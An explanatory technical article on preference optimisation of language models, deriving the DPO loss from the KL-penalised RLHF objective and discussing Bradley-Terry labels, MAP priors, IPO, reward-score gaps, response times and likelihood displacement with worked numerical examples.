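# Reward priors and maximum a posteriori objectives in preference optimisation of language models

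## How does a language model learn from comparisons between answers?

Preference optimisation is a stage in training a large language model. People, or other models standing in for them, compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the answers they preferred. This happens after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and usually after some supervised fine-tuning on example answers. A common algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses only which answer won each comparison, not how much better it was. Several later methods add that information as numerical reward scores. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the scores as prior knowledge in the Bayesian sense, hence the method's name, maximum a posteriori preference optimisation. Judging that description requires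 a little probability theory, most of which DPO already uses.

Preference tuning is now only one part of the training that follows pre-training. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025; current edition September 2026) divides this training into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert says preference tuning mostly shapes style and subtle, hard-to-quantify preferences. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human comparisons, then tune the language model against that reward model. DPO merges the last two steps into one.

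### From verdicts to rewards

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two answers, the chosen one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). In an example from Lan and colleagues, the prompt asks how many minutes, to the nearest whole number, a printer needs for 200 pages at 17 pages a minute. Both answers divide 200 by 17, get about 11.76 and round to 12. They differ in a few words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the chosen answer has a reward score of 0.95 and the rejected one has 0.91.

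Researchers collect comparisons because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one. These judgements are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two well-known RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. A useful account of such data therefore has to treat each judgement as probabilistic.

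The usual account is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for ranking items from paired contests. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt,

$$P(\text{first beats second})=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

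The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of three units gives 95%. The Elo system for chess ratings uses the same function on a different scale.

Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the result of this formula, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. So no number of comparisons between answers to the same prompt can determine the absolute level of reward. The derivation of DPO depends on this invariance.

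In the classic recipe a separate network, the reward model, estimates $r$. Engineers usually take the language model after supervised fine-tuning and add a final layer that outputs a single number. With $\phi$ for the network's parameters, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the preference pairs. Each term is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the verdict the annotator actually gave. Making the sum small makes the observed verdicts, taken together, as probable as possible. That is the definition of a maximum likelihood estimate.

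### Reward minus divergence

Once a reward model exists, the language model can be tuned to make its answers score as highly as possible. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal model under this objective puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Partial collapse has appeared in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, as repetitive and less fluent output.

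RLHF therefore maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the tuned model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model before tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the tuned model writes; it is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. The penalty also helps keep answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are accurate.

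Answers are sequences of discrete tokens, so ordinary backpropagation cannot carry gradients through the sampling step. The standard workaround was reinforcement learning, typically with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that requires the model to generate text throughout training and several large networks to run at once. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out to reach the same optimum without reinforcement learning.

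### Deriving the DPO loss

Take a single prompt and write the objective as one average over the tuned model's answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-r/\beta$, on average. The reward term can move inside the logarithm, which gives $\log\big(\pi/(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})\big)$. The denominator looks almost like a probability distribution over answers, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that:

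$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the optimal policy (a model viewed as a chooser of outputs) is $\pi^*$, the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by its exponentiated reward.

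A toy prompt with only three possible answers makes this concrete. The table takes $\beta=1$.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | Optimal probability | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

The fourth column sums to $Z=2.154$. Answer C has the highest reward but not the highest optimal probability, because its probability under the reference model is so low. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises C's optimal probability above 99.9%.

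For a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every possible answer. This is why the closed form, which earlier work had already found, was of little direct use. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second term, $\beta\log Z(x)$, depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a preference pair. It cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. In the table's last column, each implicit reward is 0.77 (the value of $\log Z$) below the true reward, but the gaps between answers are still exactly one unit.

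What remains is a probability of the observed verdict written purely in terms of language models. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown optimum gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

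The margin is the expression inside $\sigma$, the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss contains no reward model and no explicit divergence penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the divergence constraint enters only through the reference model in the two ratios.

In the original experiments, the shortcut did not make the results worse. With GPT-4 as the judge, a six-billion-parameter model tuned with DPO beat human-written summaries of Reddit posts about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. The models were small by present standards, and the experiments compared DPO with one PPO set-up.

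The exact equivalence with RLHF assumes that the policy can be any distribution over answers. Under that assumption, Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, is the implicit reward of some policy. But a network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some distributions. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that when the network cannot match $\pi^*$, the RLHF objective minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which concentrates the model on the main peaks of the optimum. DPO corresponds to minimising the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which spreads the model out to cover everything the optimum covers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) adds that in this situation the DPO solution depends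 on how often each pair occurs in the data, and can even have a lower average reward than the model before tuning.

### One pair in numbers

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected answer −22 (natural logarithms throughout). Training starts with $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both implicit rewards are zero, and so is the margin between them. The predicted chance of the observed verdict is therefore $\sigma(0)=0.5$, and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$, as it is for every pair at the start of training.

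After some updates, the log-probabilities are −18 and −27. With $\beta=0.1$, the default in the DPO paper, the implicit rewards are $0.1\times2=0.2$ and $0.1\times(-5)=-0.5$. The margin is 0.7, the predicted chance of the verdict is $\sigma(0.7)\approx0.67$, and the loss has dropped to about 0.40.

DPO is logistic regression with an elaborate input. The label is which of the two answers the annotator chose, and the loss is the ordinary log loss of a binary classifier. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes DPO this way. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, minimising the average loss over independent pairs is the same as maximising the joint probability of all the annotators' choices. DPO is therefore maximum likelihood estimation of the language model's parameters.

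When $\beta$ is small, the odds between two answers have to move far from the reference model's odds before the model can predict a verdict confidently. Predicting a verdict with 95% confidence requires a margin of 2.94. At $\beta = 0.1$, this means the odds have to shift by a factor of $e^{29.4}$, or about six trillion. A 300-token answer can produce the whole shift if each token's probability changes by only about 10%.

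The gradient shows how the loss moves the parameters. Writing $m$ for the margin,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A descent step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong verdict: 0.5 at the start of the example, 0.33 after the updates above, 0.05 at a margin of 2.94. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the language model degenerate. (An appendix to their paper prints the factor with the two answers swapped; the form given here, from the main text, is the one that follows from the loss.)

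The two answers have equal and opposite weight inside the bracket, so the loss depends only on the difference between their log-probabilities. It can therefore keep falling while the chosen answer becomes less probable. MaPPO changes the weighting by multiplying the rejected answer's term by the reward gap.

### Likelihood, prior and the MAP estimate

"Likelihood" and "prior" have precise meanings in statistics, which a coin can illustrate. Let $p$ be the unknown probability that a coin lands heads, and suppose three tosses give three heads. The likelihood of $p$ is the probability of those tosses given $p$, which is $p^3$. This is largest at $p=1$, so the maximum likelihood estimate, based on only three tosses, is that the coin never lands tails.

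Anyone who has handled coins has reason to doubt this, and a prior expresses that doubt as a probability distribution over $p$. One possible choice is a density proportional to $p^4(1-p)^4$, which peaks at one half. Multiplying the likelihood by this prior gives $p^7(1-p)^4$, which is proportional to the posterior, the distribution over $p$ after the tosses. The posterior peaks at $p=7/11\approx0.64$, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. With 300 heads in 300 tosses, the same prior would have given $304/308\approx0.99$, because the prior stays fixed while the evidence grows.

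MAP estimation maximises the log-likelihood plus the log of the prior. The prior is a function of the unknown quantity $p$, chosen without looking at the three tosses. Adjusting it after seeing the heads would count the same evidence twice. A flat prior treats every value of $p$ alike, so its log is constant and the MAP estimate equals the maximum likelihood estimate.

In DPO, the network's parameters $\theta$ replace $p$, and the annotators' verdicts replace the tosses. The loss is minus the log-likelihood, with no log-prior term. A pair judged once by one annotator is like a coin tossed once. Taken alone, its likelihood keeps rising as the margin grows, so no finite margin maximises it.

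### The prior that DPO already has

In one sense, however, DPO does start from a prior. Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimal policy as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. They treat each text $y$ as either satisfactory or not, and assume it is satisfactory with probability $e^{r(y)}$, which requires rewards to be zero or negative. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text given that it is satisfactory is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}$. This is the closed form above with $\beta=1$, and using any other $\beta$ amounts to rescaling the reward. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimal policy is the original model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. In the three-answer table, the reference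 column holds the prior and the optimal column holds the posterior.

Korbak and colleagues wrote about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but DPO is derived from the same optimum, so the reference model plays the same role in DPO. Their result describes where training would end up. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the result for an explicit penalty but doubts that it formally holds when engineers limit the divergence in other ways, such as stopping early. Practical DPO runs also stop after a limited amount of training, so the Bayesian reading is best taken as a description of their target.

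For reward-based methods, it matters more that this prior is over answers. The unknown quantity in the Bayesian reading is the answer, and the reference model assigns probabilities to texts. The coin's prior corresponds to a distribution over the parameters $\theta$ or over possible reward functions, and the DPO loss contains neither. For the printer question, the reference model gives the probability of each wording before tuning, but not whether the two wordings deserve 0.95 and 0.91, or how sure anyone should be of those scores. The two descriptions are compatible, because DPO computes a maximum likelihood estimate of $\theta$ within a family of models built around a prior over answers. A method presented as adding a prior over rewards has to include its own prior and specify which unknown that prior is over.

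### Where the answers come from

The DPO loss applies to any pair of answers, whether people or models wrote them. In offline training, for which DPO was designed, the answers are fixed before tuning begins. In online training, the current model writes the answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reserves the term "purely online" for runs that refresh the generating model after every parameter update. Iterative training lies between the two. In the version that Lan and colleagues use, the model writes answers to one portion of the prompts, a reward model ranks them, and the model trains on the resulting pairs before repeating the cycle with the next portion.

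## What does a win-or-lose label leave out?

A reward model ranks two answers by scoring each one. In the printer example from Lan and colleagues, the scores were 0.95 and 0.91, but the preference pair passed to DPO records only which answer scored higher. Human annotators usually pick the better answer without giving scores, but the pattern of their verdicts can reveal how far apart the two answers are. The information a label leaves out therefore depends on whether it came from a reward model or a person, and on how many people judged the same pair.

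### Many verdicts on the same pair

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is true and a large crowd compares the same two answers. The share $p$ that prefers the first answer then determines the reward difference $\delta$, because the logistic function has an inverse:

$$\delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A win rate of 55% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.20, and a win rate of 95% to a difference of 2.94. In this setting, binary labels lose only the constant that the model leaves undetermined for each prompt, which DPO does not need.

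Win rates can be converted into utility gaps only because annotators disagree. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out the assumptions behind this conversion in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each answer has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's utility and picks the answer that then looks better, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. Assuming a Gaussian distribution instead gives Thurstone's model. Under the logistic assumption, the utility gap for a 99% win rate is about 23 times the gap for a 55% win rate, while under the Gaussian assumption it is about 18.5 times. Win rates therefore determine which of two gaps is larger, but the ratio between the gaps depends partly on the distribution assumed for annotators' biases.

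Public chatbot arenas, where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, come close to this data-rich setting. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. In a typical preference dataset, by contrast, each answer appears in exactly one comparison.

### One verdict on each pair

A single verdict, like a single coin toss, sends the maximum likelihood estimate to its extreme, here an infinite difference. A sensible prior might seem to rescue some information about size. It rescues none if, before the comparison, either answer was equally likely to be the better one. Let the better answer lead by an amount $s$. The first answer then wins with probability

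$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(s)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-s)=\tfrac12,$$

whatever $s$ is. The verdict changes beliefs about which answer is better and leaves beliefs about the size of the lead exactly where they were.

A second, independent label on the same pair gives some information about how close the pair is. Two annotators agree 50.5% of the time on a pair with a 55% win rate, and 90.5% of the time on a pair with a 95% win rate. If every pair had the same reward difference, the 68% agreement that Korbak and colleagues cite from one RLHF project would correspond to a difference of about 1.4, but we can't tell from that average which pairs were close.

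Estimating the difference precisely takes many comparisons of the same pair. After $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. For a near-tie, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 400 comparisons, and a true difference of 0.20 is still only two standard errors from zero. Lopsided pairs need more comparisons because the estimate depends on counting upsets, which are rare.

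Reward models can learn from one verdict per pair because they predict rewards from features of the text, so a verdict on one pair informs the estimate for similar pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true preference probabilities vary smoothly enough with those features, a neural network's error in predicting them shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. DPO also shares information between pairs, through the language model's parameters. One label barely identifies the gap in its own pair, but a whole dataset can identify gaps indirectly, though only if labels on similar pairs disagree at the right rates and the network does not memorise each verdict.

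### Near-certain labels and the fixed margin of IPO

The infinite estimate also makes $\beta$ ineffective. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an answer that always beats its rival. The Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite reward difference $\delta$. At the optimum, the reference model's odds of giving the winning answer over the losing one are multiplied by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so an infinite $\delta$ drives the losing answer's probability to zero for every finite $\beta$. More generally, $\beta$ restrains the model less as the win rate approaches 100%.

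Small samples often produce unanimous labels even when the true preference is not unanimous. A response that wins 80% of comparisons on average will win three out of three about half the time, and a single verdict is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF handles such data better because its separate reward model underfits them, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO lacks this protection, although stopping training early can provide some.

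Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). DPO's objective amounts to maximising the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. IPO maximises the probability of winning, which cannot exceed one. On a dataset of preference pairs this becomes a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right].$$

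Multiplying the bracket by $\beta$ shows that every pair has the same target, a margin of one half. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of 99.3% at $\beta=0.1$, 62% at $\beta=1$ and 51% at $\beta=10$. DPO's optimum is 100% in all three cases.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on toy problems with a few possible answers and no language model. When they compared each pair of three answers once and the results formed a consistent ranking, DPO converged on the top-ranked answer at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference distribution when $\beta$ was large.

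IPO limits the margin but does not recover how strong each preference is. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that a uniform target strengthens the training signal on pairs whose true gap is below one half and weakens it on pairs whose gap is above one half. IPO gives the two printer answers the same target as a correct answer paired with a dangerous one.

IPO's target is also relative to the reference model, so IPO can reach zero loss with the ranking still wrong, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves. At $\beta=0.1$ the target is a shift of 5 in the log-odds. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 8, perfect training leaves that answer ahead by 3. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) adds that multiplying both answers' probabilities by the same factor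 changes neither the IPO loss nor the DPO loss, so neither method fully ties the model to its reference.

### Labels from a reward model

A reward model that always marks the higher-scoring answer as the winner adds no noise to the labels. A thousand repeat labels on answers scored 0.95 and 0.91 would all agree, just as they would for scores of 0.95 and 0.05. Repeating the comparison therefore can't recover the gap between the scores, as it can with human labels, which vary. The gap was available before the pipeline reduced the scores to a label.

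Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, measured the effect of leaving out the size of a preference. They scored pairs from UltraFeedback, a large set of chat and reasoning answers, with an existing reward model and used them to train a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with two methods. DPO received only the sign of each score difference. Their own variant, cardinal DPO, received the difference itself and used a squared error to pull the margin towards it. Cardinal DPO's gain in mean reward over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The two methods performed about equally on pairs with small score differences, and cardinal DPO's advantage grew with the difference.

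The reward model that supplied the training signal also graded the results, so the experiment measures how much of a known target disappears when only signs remain. It does not test whether people would prefer the resulting model. The experiment also changed both the loss and the data; a run with squared error on the signs alone would have separated the two effects. Still, the comparison is a good reason to keep scores that already exist, whether through a regression like this one, soft labels or margin targets.

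### Two-stage training with the same labels

DPO can do worse than two-stage RLHF for reasons other than missing information in the labels. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels and perfect optimisation, judging both by true reward minus the divergence penalty. If the language model and the reward model can both represent what they have to learn, the methods tie, as the derivation of DPO implies. If only the language model cannot, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model cannot, the advantage reverses. If neither can, either method can win.

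A problem with three answers shows how DPO loses. Answers A and B have the same positive reward, and C has zero. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The language model is so limited that C's score always lies halfway between the scores of A and B, which means that it can only produce probabilities proportional to

$$e^{s},\quad e^{-s},\quad 1$$

for A, B and C, with a single adjustable number $s$. Raising $s$ lifts A above C but pushes B below C by the same factor.

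DPO fits all the comparisons at once. A and B beat C equally often, so the effects of those comparisons on $s$ cancel, and the tie between A and B also favours $s=0$. DPO therefore stays at the uniform distribution however large the reward or small $\beta$ is. RLHF learns the true rewards first and can then give up probability on B. With a reward of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the best available policy puts almost all its probability on A (or equally well on B) and scores about 0.89 after the penalty, compared with 0.67 for the uniform policy.

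The example depends on the reward model being less restricted than the language model. Shi and colleagues also construct the reverse case, in which the reward model has the halfway restriction and the language model has none. The reward model then gives all three answers the same reward, so RLHF leaves the language model at the reference distribution, while DPO finds the optimum. In their experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, RLHF likewise beat online DPO when they froze half of the language model's layers, and lost to it when they weakened the reward model instead.

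With limited data, learning the reward first has a separate, proven advantage. Suppose answers have two tokens, and the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $D$ features. From $n$ comparisons, a reward model restricted to $k$ features can reduce its squared error to the order of $k\log D/n$. DPO's squared error is at least on the order of $D/n$, because its probability for the first token must also reflect how well the answer is likely to continue, which mixes the simple reward with the reference model's probabilities.

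The theorem is narrower than that contrast suggests. It covers a linear model of two-token answers in which the second token's parameters are already known, and its lower bound on DPO's error applies only once $n$ is at least of the order of $D^2$. In that range, the guarantee for the computationally efficient reward estimator, $\sqrt{k\log D/n}$, is weaker than $D/n$, so the proven separation relies on the estimator that needs more computation. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of features mattered. At 5% of 4,096 features, $k\log D$ is about 0.42 times $D$, which is little more than a twofold advantage if the constants are equal. Their GPT-2 experiments, which used between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, do support the direction of the result, because a separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data shrank.

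### Asking people for more than a verdict

Whitfill and Slocum argue that binary labels are the wrong data, so using them better cannot be enough. They prove that no algorithm that receives only ordinal labels (which answer is better) can always select the model a developer would prefer. For example, one candidate model may be better on a medical prompt and another on a style prompt. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm must select the same model for both, and one developer gets the model they like less.

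The proof assumes that the developer's preference fully determines each label. If verdicts are instead noisy and follow a Bradley-Terry model, win rates could in principle supply the missing weights. Whitfill and Slocum reply that win rates measure agreement, which is a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone would reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake or one with dangerous medical advice, so the two errors would look equally serious. This objection is harder to meet than the theorem because collecting more verdicts does not answer it.

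The weights matter when a model cannot improve on every prompt at once. In one DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, loss ended higher than it began on 27% of validation prompts. To obtain weights, they asked annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with the other. Five annotators did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took 6–10% longer than only picking the better answer.

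Whitfill and Slocum also report that these values have a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, which they take as evidence against Bradley-Terry. That inference is weak because the model, which restricts how judgements of a single pair vary, allows gaps to vary in any way from one pair to another.

Their training results are more informative. In a small test where annotators could judge whole models that differed on three prompts, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83%. In full-scale training, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often on held-out pairs (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting those pairs by willingness to pay put cardinal DPO ahead, 56.7% to 52.8%, while ordinary DPO did better on purely stylistic differences, 66.7% to 55.6%. Using willingness to pay mostly changed which comparisons the model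 got right, as expected from the argument.

Response times are a cheaper source of the same kind of information. People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. The standard account is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates noisily at a speed set by the reward difference until it reaches one of two thresholds. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a version whose choice probabilities match Bradley-Terry exactly. With the thresholds at $\pm1$ and the choice $Y$ recorded as $+1$ or $-1$,

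$$\frac{\delta}{2}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]},$$

where $T$ is the decision time without the time spent reading. They prove that the variance of a label-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the reward, while their estimator's variance grows only linearly. The table applies their formulas to a single pair and counts the comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1 in $\delta$.

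| Win rate | Reward difference | Mean decision time (exact tie = 1) | Comparisons, labels only | Comparisons, labels and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 400 | 400 |
| 73% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 510 | 430 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.61 | 2,100 | 650 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.43 | 10,100 | 940 |

Response times help most when verdicts are nearly unanimous, and hardly at all with near-ties. A training method could use them to identify strong preferences, but they would not make it much easier to measure a difference of 0.2.

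*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reaches a related result for models that infer a new person's preferences from examples in the prompt. These models cannot do this for every unseen person from binary labels alone, but they can when the labels come with response times. Both results assume the drift-diffusion model is correct. Decision time is harder to isolate for text than for images because reading time depends on the passage, and Sawarni and colleagues ran their preference-learning experiments on images and synthetic data.

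Allowing annotators to declare a tie is simpler still. In the account from Sun and colleagues, each annotator perceives some difference between the answers. Suppose that annotators call a tie whenever the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold $\alpha$. Then

$$P(\text{first wins})=\sigma(\delta-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{second wins})=\sigma(-\delta-\alpha),$$

and a tie takes the remaining probability. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed an equivalent extension of the Bradley-Terry model in 1967. With $\alpha=0.5$, annotators call a tie 24% of the time when the difference is 0.20 and 5% of the time when it is 2.94. A single tie therefore makes the small difference about five times as likely relative to the large one, whereas a single forced verdict tells an observer nothing about size. A tie also has a finite maximum likelihood estimate, namely a difference of zero. The standard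 DPO loss has no place for such a pair, because it requires a chosen and a rejected answer. The weakness of the approach is the threshold, which may differ between annotators and which the model has to estimate.

### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend classification by arguing that many uses of a reward model need only the order of the answers. If a system generates several answers and returns the highest-scoring one, any increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same answer. They call this requirement order consistency and show that an ordinary binary classifier can meet it as well as a Bradley-Terry model can. Their experiments, more than 12,000 runs with six base language models and two datasets, support classifiers as a practical alternative.

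The defence applies to picking the best of several answers but not to the objective behind DPO, whose optimum depends on the size of each reward. In the three-answer table used earlier to derive DPO, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and answer C had an optimal probability of 34%. Changing C's reward from 2 to 4 keeps the answers in the same order but raises that probability to 79%.

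## Does training on comparisons make good answers less likely?

Perfect training on the three-answer example raises the probability of B and C, the two better answers, but real DPO runs often leave the chosen answers less probable than before. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin. In the earlier worked example, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers ended at −18 and −27. If they had ended at −25 and −34, the margin and the loss would have been the same, but the chosen answer would have been about 150 times less probable than at the start.

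During training, the average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Probabilities sum to one, so when the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability, other answers must gain it. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

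### How an upward push produces a fall

The DPO gradient pushes the chosen answer up, so permission from the loss does not explain why the answer goes down. The explanation is that both answers share the same parameters. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step on one pair, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the chosen answer's log-probability by approximately

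$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big).$$

The first term in the bracket directly raises the log-probability of the chosen answer. The second is a side effect of pushing the rejected answer down, and it is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. The chosen answer becomes less likely when the side effect is larger than the direct increase. For a single pair, this can happen only if the rejected answer's gradient is longer than the chosen answer's. The gap between the log-probabilities still widens, because its change is proportional to $\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, which cannot be negative.

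### Conflicting measurements

In *Smaug* (2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues reported this fall in probability and, according to Razin and colleagues, attributed it to pairs of answers that differ by only a few edits. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues found that it does not always happen in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). Both the chosen and rejected answers became less probable when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions with simulated preferences. But when they trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, the chosen answers became more probable and the rejected ones less. They suggested that the larger model had enough capacity to separate the answers, and that UltraFeedback's pairs are easier to separate because they often contain one answer from a stronger model and one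 from a weaker model.

The direction of the change must also depend on details beyond the model and dataset, such as the learning rate, the length of training or which answers the researchers tracked. Tajwar and colleagues describe their Mistral set-up as the same as that of a chatbot called Zephyr. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, also trained on UltraFeedback, starting from Zephyr's supervised model, but the chosen answers' implicit rewards fell below zero.

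A fall in the chosen answers' probability did not mean a worse model. On AlpacaFarm, Tajwar and colleagues compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone. Supervised fine-tuning made both the chosen and the rejected answers more probable, but DPO achieved the higher average reward under the reward model that the researchers treated as the true standard.

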